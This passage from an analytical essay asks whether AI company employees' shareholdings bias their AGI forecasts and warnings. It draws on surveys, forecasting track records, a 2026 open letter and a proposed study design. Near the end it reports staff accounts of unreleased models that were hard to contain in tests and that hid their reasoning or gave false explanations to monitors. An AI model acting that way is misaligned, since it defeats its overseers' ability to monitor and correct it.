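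The promise also did not cover predictions that AGI would arrive soon. It applied to statements meant to harm OpenAI's reputation, and OpenAI was publicly predicting early dates itself. As Piper recounts, a recruitment page for the superalignment team said that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could arrive within the decade. The people who spoke out in the summer of 2024 complained about safety and secrecy. Kokotajlo, quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to build AGI first, which gives little reason to think he had been hiding a belief that AGI was far away.

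Sceptics may have had more reason to be careful. Saying "AGI is 20 years away" harms nobody's reputation, but "OpenAI is nowhere near AGI and its investors are overpaying" could easily count as disparagement. Suppose 30 of 100 former employees expect AGI late, and a third of those 30 keep quiet. The public then hears from 90 people, of whom 20, or 22%, expect AGI late. No former employee is known to have withheld a forecast for this reason. If any sceptics did, the agreements made OpenAI's former staff look more united in expecting AGI soon than they were.

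## Whether timelines differ between people with and without a stake

The fourth premise is that no other influence on safety staff outweighs or corrects the effect of their equity. If all four premises hold, safety staff should expect AGI earlier than similar people who own no shares. No major survey has compared those two groups directly. The closest substitutes compare people in the AI industry with academics, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public, and they found smaller differences than the dispute over bias would suggest.

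### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The most useful comparison comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people make predictions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys, begun in June 2025, of a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The Institute put the same questions to 60 superforecasters, who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, and to about 1,400 members of the public. Experts receive $2,000 a year for taking part, and scoring rules reward them for honest answers.

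In 68 of the forecasts, one direction clearly meant faster AI progress. Comparing every pair of the four expert groups on each of these forecasts gave 408 comparisons. Only 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Murphy and colleagues say this raises questions about the popular idea that employees of AI companies are more optimistic about fast progress.

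The result is evidence against a large effect of equity, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. Only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and the paper doesn't report how many of them worked on safety. The Institute recorded people's age, education, experience and whether they worked at a leading AI company, but it does not list equity among the variables.

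The groups were also small. If AGI dates have a standard deviation of eight years, as assumed earlier, a comparison of 76 people with 76 others has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 3.6 years. For the same chance, comparing the 20 employees of leading companies with the 263 experts outside industry would require a gap of about 5.2 years. If everyone in the industry group leaned six years early, the upper bound suggested by the lawsuit experiments, the difference would probably have shown up in the panel. A one-year lean would probably have gone undetected, since detecting it takes about 1,000 people in each group.

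Staff at leading AI companies were also less willing to take part, making up 18% of those the Institute invited but only 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues gave the employees' answers extra weight to compensate, but weighting can't correct for differences between the employees who answered and those who didn't. A researcher with $10 million of shares has little financial reason to fill in monthly surveys for $2,000 a year, so those who answered may well have smaller stakes or an unusual interest in forecasting.

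The panel's experts gave an average of 23% to a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by the end of 2030, and the public gave 26%. As *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) pointed out, the question asked what percentage of the panel would pick each scenario as the best match, so the widely quoted 23% is easy to misread as the probability of that scenario. Someone certain that 23% of the panel would pick "rapid" and the rest "moderate" would answer 23%, while giving "rapid" no chance of being the majority's choice. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* record that the Institute revised its report. The problem affects comparisons between groups less than the 23% itself, because everyone answered the same question.

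A second survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), also found small differences. It ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals, 25 policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The average probability of rapid progress by 2030 was 14.0% among economists, 12.6% among superforecasters and 18.1% among the public. The paper pools the industry professionals and policy researchers as "AI experts", and the middle half of that group gave between 5% and 20%, almost the same range as the economists.

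The AI experts stood out more when they predicted how rapid progress would affect the economy. In that scenario, their median forecast for US growth in the late 2040s was 5.3% a year, compared with 3.5% for the economists. Shareholders have an interest in AI being profitable as well as early, so equity might affect this forecast too. But nearly half of the AI experts worked in policy, and the results aren't reported separately for industry staff, so we can't tell whether they caused the difference.

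### Dates for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports AGI forecasts that the Institute's panel made in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Panelists gave the probability that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed, and then the year in which they expected this if it happened.

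The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, assuming it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying these gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The published summary doesn't separate company employees from the other experts.

Forecasts from elsewhere use different definitions. Metaculus is a website that combines predictions from anyone who wants to contribute. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that nearly 2,000 people have contributed to its AGI forecast. AI Impacts, a research group, has for years surveyed researchers who have published at AI conferences. Its 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, but it predates most of the progress that has changed people's minds.

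| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents | 2023 | AI outperforms humans at all tasks | Median 2047 |
| Heads of frontier AI companies | Mostly 2025 | Human-level or superhuman AI | 2026 to 2029 |
| Metaculus forecasters | February 2026 | AGI, under a four-part definition | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| The Institute's experts | Spring 2026 | AGI, as defined above | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
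| The Institute's superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AGI, as defined above | Median 2047, if before 2100 |

The company heads' forecasts differ from those of the Institute's experts by more than 20 years. Equity can't plausibly explain most of that gap, since even the lawsuit experiments suggest an effect of no more than six years. Some of the gap comes from definitions, because the Institute counts a system as AGI only if it excels in every non-physical occupation at a reasonable price. Taking part in Metaculus doesn't give forecasters a stake in AI companies, yet their median is 17 years earlier than the experts'. That difference between two groups without an obvious stake is larger than any experiment suggests a stake would produce.

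### Forecasts from before the stake

Earlier forecasts by the same people can show whether the belief or the shares came first. At the end of 2009, Shane Legg, now chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote on his blog that roughly human-level AI would most likely arrive in about 2025, with an average estimate of 2028. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Two years after the blog post, when he held shares as a founder, he left the forecast unchanged. In a 2023 interview he gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.

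Over those 14 years Legg's stake grew from nothing to a founder's share in a company that Google bought for hundreds of millions of dollars, but his predicted date for AGI hardly moved. Selection would produce this pattern, because Legg expected AGI within 20 years and then started a company to build it. The shares may still have influenced him, since without them he might have moved the date later in years when progress disappointed him. He also has a reputational stake in the date, which he has defended since 2009.

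Daniel Kokotajlo's record is harder to interpret because he expected rapid progress before OpenAI gave him any equity. He published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, before he worked there. The post imagined the future of AI year by year, and anticipated models that reason in written steps, training runs costing $100 million and American export controls on AI chips.

In November 2023, while Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI and held its profit participation units, he took part in a published debate about when AI would be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs. His median was four years away, in 2027. Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy said 13 years, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI said 40. The equity holder had the earliest date, as the bias hypothesis predicts, but the three were debating because they disagreed, so they are not a representative sample.

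Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 expecting to lose his units, and for a while his dates moved later. His forecasts since then mostly concern an "Automated Coder", AI so useful that a frontier company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it to write code. At the start of 2026 his median for this was late 2029. Since coding is only one kind of remote work, this was considerably slower than the 2023 forecast. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved the median up to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again, and by November Kokotajlo expected AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027.

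Kokotajlo's return to early dates in 2026 doesn't fit the explanation that he came to doubt early AGI because he had lost his financial stake, although his forecasts through the end of 2025 would have fit it. But he is a poor example of a forecaster without a stake, even though people often cite him as one. His expectation of losing his units lasted only a few weeks, and he may still own them.

Kokotajlo's co-author Eli Lifland, who never worked at OpenAI, is a rough comparison. In April 2026, both moved their dates for the Automated Coder by a similar amount in response to the same new data. Equity may have affected Kokotajlo's starting estimate, but it isn't needed to explain the change.

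### People who left and insiders who expect a longer wait

Leaving a company rarely removes a person's stake in AI. Jacob Coxon, for instance, left Anthropic before his equity vested but still held equity in OpenAI. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its superalignment team, in April 2024. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, an essay in which he called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible, and then started a fund to invest in the growth of AI. Anyone who believes AGI is close has a reason to buy shares in AI companies, so former employees with short timelines and no stake are bound to be rare.

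Not everyone with a large stake has short timelines, either. Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, whose sole purpose is to build superhuman AI. In November 2025 he estimated that AI that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. Andrej Karpathy, another of OpenAI's founding staff, said a month earlier that AGI was about a decade away. Yann LeCun argued for years as Meta's chief AI scientist that language models would not lead to human-level AI. He left to start a company based on a different approach, so he now has a financial interest in being right.

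In the statements Murphy and colleagues collected, company heads with more financial exposure to AI tended to predict earlier dates. Dario Amodei, whose wealth is in a company that does only AI, predicted systems at the level of Nobel Prize winners by 2026 or 2027. Demis Hassabis, whose employer's parent company earns most of its money from advertising, said in August 2025 that AGI might take five to ten years, possibly at the lower end of that range. But Legg, who has the same employer as Hassabis, expected AGI by about 2028, so colleagues paid in the same stock can differ by several years. A few famous people are too small a sample to settle whether financial exposure affects timelines.

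### How the forecasts have turned out

So far, the people who expected slow AI progress have mostly been the ones proved wrong. If a stake in early AGI were the main reason for short timelines, the people with short timelines should have been wrong instead.

The Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 169 people between June and October 2022. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups underestimated AI progress. For example, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance and experts an 8.6% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July 2025.

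The newer panel made the same kind of error. Its median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might take a mathematics PhD student several days each. The score reached 94% by September 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Experts also gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by the end of 2027. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for such a feat was about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the problems in September 2026, although formal validation for the prize could take several years. Some panelists had chosen low numbers because of such delays, as the prize committee must wait at least two years before paying out.

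METR, the evaluation nonprofit, measures AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. In November 2026 METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. Kokotajlo, whose public forecasts are among the most aggressive, had assumed slower growth. Until early 2026 he used a doubling time of 5.5 months, which multiplies time horizons by about four and a half in a year, and he then shortened it to four months.

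Forecasts from the Institute's panel were further behind the models' progress. The panel forecast a stricter measure, the length of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In spring 2026 the median expert expected this to reach eight hours in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037. The measure passed three hours while the survey was still open. At METR's rate of doubling, going from three hours to eight takes about five months.

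Todd ranks forecasters by their accuracy over the past 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as things they expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18. Todd isn't a neutral judge, because he argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030 and sits on the panel he is scoring. But he counts his own forecasts among those that were too slow, and anyone can check the benchmark scores.

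Most forecasters who expect slower progress predicted no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. AGI, as usually defined, could do most jobs, so someone could have been wrong about every benchmark and still be right that AGI is decades away.

### What accuracy says about bias

Suppose an observer in early 2025 thinks it equally likely that company staff expect AGI soon mainly because they know more or mainly because they own shares. If knowledge is the main cause, the observer gives a 60% chance that progress over the next 18 months will be as fast as the staff expect. If share ownership is the main cause, the observer gives it 20%. Once the fast progress has happened, the observer should raise the probability that knowledge is the main cause from 50% to 75%.

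These probabilities are invented, but any reasonable choice has the same effect, because fast progress is more likely if the people who predicted it had good reasons. The benchmarks are closer to one large piece of evidence than to dozens of separate confirmations, though, because they all rose together as the same few models improved.

A small bias could easily go unnoticed in this record. An employee who would otherwise expect AGI in 2031, but says 2030 because of their shares, makes nearly the same predictions for 2026 as an unbiased colleague, so benchmark scores from 2026 can't reveal the bias. Bias can even improve accuracy when everyone else is making the opposite mistake. If the evidence supported 2033, equity moved an employee's forecast to 2032, and AGI arrives in 2030, the biased forecast will be closer.

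Todd's finding about the company heads leaves room for some bias. If their AGI forecasts are off by the same proportion as their forecasts of nearer events, something they expect in three years will take between three and nine. But company heads have the strongest reasons to talk up progress in public, so their record may be a poor guide to what their safety staff believe. Nobody has published a scored record of safety staff's forecasts as a group.

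### What employees know that outsiders don't

Staff at frontier companies use models months before the public can. If a company's best unreleased model is six months ahead of what is on sale, a sensible outsider should reach the employee's view about six months later. Outsiders should therefore keep moving towards insiders' views as models come out if inside information explains insiders' short timelines, but new models should give them no particular reason to move closer if the explanation is equity.

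Outsiders' views have moved closer to those of insiders, though not steadily. In 2025 and 2026, the Institute asked its panel to rate AI's likely effect on society by 2040, on a scale where level 8 is comparable to the effect of electricity and level 9 to that of agriculture. The average rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts. But between February 2025 and February 2026, the median forecast date for AGI on Metaculus became two years later, even though companies kept releasing new models.

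In autumn 2026, a METR report made inside information public all at once, which is rare. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

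Before the METR report, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that by the end of 2028 a frontier company would rather do its research with AI systems alone than with a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Afterwards, he and all his co-authors thought this would probably happen in 2027, and they name the report as the biggest single reason. Learning what was happening inside one company thus shifted the timelines of a group of outside forecasters about as much as the wheat-price experiment suggests equity might shift an employee's. Anthropic staff presumably knew some of what the report revealed earlier.

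However, information from inside a company can reflect its employees' bias. One of the group's methods extrapolates from staff's own reports of how much faster AI makes them work, and Lifland and colleagues warn that these reports may be too optimistic. If employees who hold shares overestimate how much AI helps them, outsiders who rely on their estimates will make the same error. Measuring how long a team takes to finish a standard project with and without AI would be safer.

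Missing answers also weaken the survey evidence. Murphy and colleagues mention that several panelists skip questions because they have insider information. The panel therefore loses some answers from the people whose forecasts would be most informative, which could make company staff look more like everyone else.

Using a strong model every day may change people's minds even when they learn nothing they couldn't have read in test results. Kokotajlo first assumed that an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, then cut this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Anyone could buy access to that model, so he needed neither equity nor secret access to form this impression. It is unclear whether such impressions improve forecasts. A person who watches a model finish a week's work overnight learns something real about its abilities, but may forget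 about the many jobs it can't do.

### Friends, neighbours and funders

Some Anthropic employees think their equity affects their views much less than the people around them do. One who holds shares wrote in an online discussion that the distortions from one's social and professional environment seemed "vastly larger", and that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco easily has ten times the effect. This is plausible, since employees hear their colleagues' opinions every day and may look at the share price once a week. But it is better treated as a hypothesis than as a finding, because the lawsuit experiments showed that people are poor judges of their own biases.

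The same circles extend well beyond the companies. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field in which researchers at companies and nonprofits share offices, friends, partners and donors, and where groupthink can be mistaken for truth. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier companies. Many of the donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and has AI as one of its main concerns. One donor, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, and it helped pay for the Institute's panel under its old name, Open Philanthropy.

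The panel offers a weak test of this explanation. People with ties to effective altruism made up 28% of the experts who answered but only 14% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reduced their weight to about 12%, and the overall results did not change meaningfully. Social circles could still matter. If this group expected AGI ten years earlier than everyone else, cutting its share from 28% to 12% would move the average by only 1.6 years, which is easy to overlook when experts disagree by decades.

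Social pressure can also make timelines longer. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed concern about AI's existential risks as "very fringe". A young researcher who expected AGI by 2030 but whose colleagues held that view had good reason to keep quiet about it, or to talk themselves out of it. So academics' timelines can't be treated as an unbiased standard for measuring the error in company staff's timelines.

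Nonprofit researchers are an imperfect comparison group too. Their jobs come with no options in a frontier company, but their donors give because they think dangerous AI may be close. If everyone became convinced that AGI was 40 years away, much of that money would probably go elsewhere. A nonprofit salary is a far smaller stake than $10 million of Anthropic shares, but it also gives researchers a reason to favor short timelines.

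### A study that could separate the causes

Anthropic's listing makes it possible to measure the effect of equity on timelines directly. Employees may sell a further 35% of their stock after the company reports its 2026 earnings, and the rest later. An outside research group could ask employee volunteers now for their probabilities of AGI by the end of 2028, 2030, 2035 and 2045, and ask again after each opportunity to sell. It would have to keep the answers secret from the company and from investors, so that nobody could gain or suffer from giving them. Prizes for accuracy on questions that will be settled within a year would encourage people to take the survey seriously.

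Comparing staff who sell their shares with staff who don't would give the wrong answer, because those sceptical of short timelines have more reason to sell. It would be much better for Anthropic to draw lots, letting half of the volunteers sell three months before the others and compensating the second group if the price fell in the meantime. The two groups would have the same colleagues and see the same models, and would differ only in how much of their wealth depended on the company.

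Asking the same people twice also reduces the number needed. If answers have a standard deviation of eight years and a person's first and second answers have a correlation of 0.9, the change between them has a standard deviation of about 3.6 years. Around 200 people in each group would be enough to detect a shift of one year, instead of 1,000. But selling 35% of a holding might remove only 35% of the effect, and detecting a shift that small would take about 1,600 people in each group, well over half of Anthropic's staff. The experiment would work much better if the first group could sell everything.

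To test the rival explanations, the researchers would need to ask the same questions of people who share only some of the employees' circumstances.

| Group | Shares in the company | Early access to its models | Same social circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff who have kept their shares | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety staff who have sold them all | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outside evaluators | No | Some | Yes |
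| Nonprofit researchers without access | No | No | Yes |
| University researchers elsewhere | No | No | Little |

If the median dates, from the top row to the bottom, were 2029, 2030, 2031, 2032 and 2040, equity would account for at most one year of the 11-year gap, access to models for about two, and social surroundings for up to eight. These would be upper limits, because people also choose their jobs and friends partly based on what they already believe. Forecasts that participants wrote down before taking their current jobs would help correct for that.

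A smaller experiment could separate the effect of inside information from that of daily contact with strong models. A company could let half of a group of outside forecasters use an unreleased model for two weeks, and give the other half only a full report of its test results. If the first half then expected AGI much sooner than the second, that would suggest that using a model shortens people's timelines more than information alone does.

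The study of share sales could still miss an effect that began years ago, because a belief can outlast the stake that shaped it, as it did in the courtroom experiment. A study of new hires would be a cleaner test. A company could ask candidates for a forecast before making an offer, randomly vary how much of each new hire's pay comes in shares rather than cash of equal value, and ask again a year later. Anthropic's staff grew by more than 4,000 between the end of 2024 and September 2026, so a fast-growing company could find enough participants in a single year.

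## What a shareholder's forecast or warning is worth as evidence

Until someone runs such a study, outsiders have to decide how far to believe an AI company employee who says AGI is near or dangerous while owning shares whose price may depend on it.

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Suppose an Anthropic researcher with $5 million of company shares argues that AGI is near because the length of tasks models can complete doubles every few months. Anyone can check the doubling against METR's measurements and consider whether the trend will last. The shares have no bearing on either question, so a critic who mentions only the shares hasn't answered the argument.

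Much of what insiders tell the public is bare testimony, though. If the researcher says "I've used our next model, and AGI is two years away", listeners have nothing to check. What the researcher's word is worth depends on how likely they would be to say the same thing if it were false, and a financial stake can make that more likely. (Even a good argument from a shareholder may leave out the facts that point the other way.)

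### How far to discount a forecast

The size of the discount can be calculated, here with invented numbers. An outsider starts with a probability of 0.3 that AGI is near. A neutral expert says "near" with probability 0.8 if AGI is near and 0.2 if it isn't, so hearing "near" should multiply the outsider's odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4. That raises the odds from 3 to 7 (a probability of 0.3) to 12 to 7 (a probability of about 0.63).

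A biased expert knows just as much but, because of their shares, says "near" half the times when the neutral expert would say "not near". The biased expert says "near" with probability 0.9 if AGI is near and 0.6 if it isn't. Hearing "near" from this expert multiplies the outsider's odds that AGI is near by only 1.5, which raises the outsider's probability to about 0.39.

If either expert says "not near", the probability falls to about 0.10. The biased expert says this half as often as the neutral one, whether or not AGI is near, so the statement is equally strong evidence from either. This is why a statement against interest is still good evidence. It can even be stronger evidence than a neutral expert's statement if shares sway people mainly when the evidence is mixed, because shareholders will then say "not near" only when the evidence for it is strong. US courts reason similarly. They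 normally exclude second-hand statements, but if the speaker can't testify, they may admit one so damaging to the speaker's finances that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true.

| Who speaks | Says "near" if it is | Says "near" if it isn't | Probability after "near" | Probability after "not near" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral expert | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
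| Expert whose shares reverse one "not near" in ten | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Expert whose shares reverse half of them | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Neutral but poorly informed outsider | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

The experiments described earlier give some idea of which row is realistic. Suppose experts say "near" when their best-guess date falls before some cut-off, and those dates have the eight-year standard deviation assumed before. A bias of roughly six years, the upper bound from the lawsuit experiments, would then reverse half of the "not near" verdicts. A bias of little more than a year, as the wheat-price experiment suggested, would reverse one in ten. So the discount for a typical shareholder is probably closer to the drop from 0.63 to 0.56 than to the drop from 0.63 to 0.39.

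The bottom row shows the risk of listening only to people with no stake. The word of a neutral outsider who is right 60% of the time is no stronger evidence than the heavily biased insider's when both say "near", and much weaker when both say "not near".

To weigh a claim this way, an outsider has to know which views would benefit the speaker. Yann LeCun's doubts about language models, for example, were arguably against his interest while he was paid in Meta's stock, but they suit the company he has since founded.

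### Ten colleagues who agree

Suppose ten employees, each with the heavier bias, all say "near". If they judged independently, each statement would multiply the outsider's odds by 1.5, so all ten would multiply them by about 58 and raise the outsider's probability from 0.3 to 0.96. If all ten are repeating a view they worked out together, their statements count as one, and the probability rises only to 0.39.

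An outsider seldom knows which of these is true. Someone who thinks them equally likely should assign a probability of 0.47, far closer to the lower figure. With a thousand unanimous employees instead of ten, the probability drops back to 0.39, because a thousand people who judged separately would almost never all agree. Unanimity in a large enough group is therefore mainly a sign that its members have been talking to each other.

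Agreement among staff of different companies should count for more than agreement within one company, because they have seen different unreleased models. But many of them share friends, funders and former employers, which makes their views less independent.

### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and progress could then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of pacing automated AI development.

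The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) points out that the insiders did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Some news coverage missed this, including ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

The signatories included Dario Amodei, at least four of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

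Both companies had filed confidentially in June to list their shares, so the letter can be read as a warning that went against their financial interest. People about to sell shares to the public don't usually tell buyers that the product may escape control, or invite the government to prepare a brake that could stop a company from training the models its value depends on.

On the other reading, the letter also advertises the product. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, notes that within a fortnight in June both companies published warnings about the pace of AI, released their most powerful models and filed to go public. The media scholar Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, accepts that the risks may be real and that the people warning of them may mean it. But he argues that investors who pay trillions of dollars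 for companies need to believe the technology is extraordinarily powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilisation. In his view the warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or not".

To judge the two readings, we can take the letter's claims one at a time. The claim that companies are close to automating their research is a forecast of fast progress that suits shareholders, so the discount above applies in full. The claim that the resulting systems might be uncontrollable suits them much less, because businesses don't want to hand their data to software that nobody can control. The value of the request to the government as evidence depends on how the slowdown would work. If it applied to every company, all of them would lose some growth, but the leading companies would keep their lead.

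Many critics focused on that last point, and the AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) collects their objections. Adam Thierer, for instance, thought it outrageous that the two leading companies wanted worldwide limits on the whole sector. The Next Web calls the suspicion that they want to shut out competitors "a charge, not a proven motive". The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. His objection is to the policy and is not evidence of whether the signatories believed what they signed.

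Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, questioned their good faith: "It is their company. They could just stop." The usual reply is that a company that stops alone loses its place to a less careful rival. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma. The reply is reasonable, but someone who simply wanted to keep making money would say the same thing. Sinofsky's remark does establish that signing required a much smaller sacrifice than stopping would.

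Most employees risked very little by signing the letter. Anthropic's chief executive had signed it too, so nobody there had much to fear. At OpenAI, Sam Altman told reporters that the company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios. akrolsmir (2026), who saved a copy of the list on the code-sharing site GitHub on the day of publication, counted 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. Some of the anonymous signatories may have feared trouble with their employers or colleagues, though others may just have wanted to avoid publicity.

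The number of signatures is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. More than a thousand people agreed to one text, which one of their employers had helped to write, and the people who disagreed had no list to sign. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* cites a count by Andrew Trask, who estimated each workforce's size from LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff, or 4% overall. The ranking fits the view that the warnings are advertising, because Anthropic's staff gain most when investors get excited about AI, but selection explains it equally well, because Anthropic has always recruited people who worry about AI.

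Meta is a better comparison. On the day Zhao signed, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, complained that his rivals' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Both men own Meta stock, so the stock alone can't have determined what they said. Zhao also probably had more to lose by signing than an Anthropic employee did, since he was publicly disagreeing with his boss.

The letter's wording is mild for an advertisement meant to frighten people. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned for many years that superhuman AI could kill everyone, went through the letter clause by clause and found it "softpedaling". He objected that engineers who thought a bridge might well collapse wouldn't begin by promising dramatically better commutes. Mowshowitz, who admires the letter, thinks its drafters deliberately left out the worst dangers so that more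 people would sign. If he is right, the letter is guarded speech, but it understates how alarmed many signatories were. Some added personal comments, and Leo Gao of OpenAI used his to describe a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

### The report of November 2026

Employees who spoke anonymously sounded even more alarmed. Five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. She had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They described models that were hard or even impossible to contain in tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or gave false explanations to the people monitoring them. Some thought researchers could fix these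 problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (2026) treated this as bad news for investors, because a company earns no revenue from a model it holds back. An enthusiast could read the same report as good news, because it said that both companies had far stronger models than any on sale, and that a mathematician at Anthropic had used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

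Some of what the sources told Mills is poor advertising for their companies, especially in the week of a stock market listing. They feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought their executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. Speaking to a journalist was also risky for them, because OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers the month before in a dispute over confidential information.

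The report is much weaker evidence of how many employees agree. Anthropic and OpenAI have about 16,000 staff between them by Trask's count, and worried people have more reason to call a journalist. If only a tenth of the staff were worried, but they were ten times as likely to talk as the rest, they would make up just over half of the sources. Because the sources are anonymous, readers also can't tell what each one owns, or whether several of them work in the same office and share one opinion.

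### What would tell the readings apart

Serazio already grants that the signatories may be sincere, so evidence of their sincerity would not refute him. It does count against the cruder theory that warnings of danger are a publicity stunt. David Krueger, the Montreal professor quoted earlier, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that this theory is "demonstrably false", because researchers had such concerns decades before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. He said chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, according to openparliament.ca. A belief that predates the shares can't have come from them, though the shares may still affect when and how loudly people express it.

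People who use a warning only as advertising should be calmer in private, but the sources in the November report expressed, if anything, more worry in private than the companies did in public. Internal messages that came out in a lawsuit would be stronger evidence, because nobody wrote them for a journalist.

Share sales are a less useful guide to employees' beliefs about AGI than they appear. An employee may sell to buy a house, and one who expects a catastrophe has no reason to prefer cash to shares.

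The most informative test of a warning is whether people stand by it once it becomes expensive. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". On 30 November, six days after her report, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause meant giving up sales, but it seems weaker evidence for shareholders' warnings because the share price went up (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

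An earlier example assumed that holding back an important model would lower the price by 10%. Here the price rose, so the pause made Anthropic's shareholders richer that day. Investors may have concluded that the next model must be remarkable, as the advertising reading predicts. They may just as well have expected a short pause, or felt relieved that the company was less likely to cause a disaster. A single day's price also reflects other news.

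The rise also doesn't show what Amodei expected. How strongly a sacrifice counts as evidence of belief depends on how much the person expected to lose, and he could easily have thought the shares would fall. The next chief executive to announce a pause will know that Anthropic's price rose, so the same announcement will be weaker evidence.

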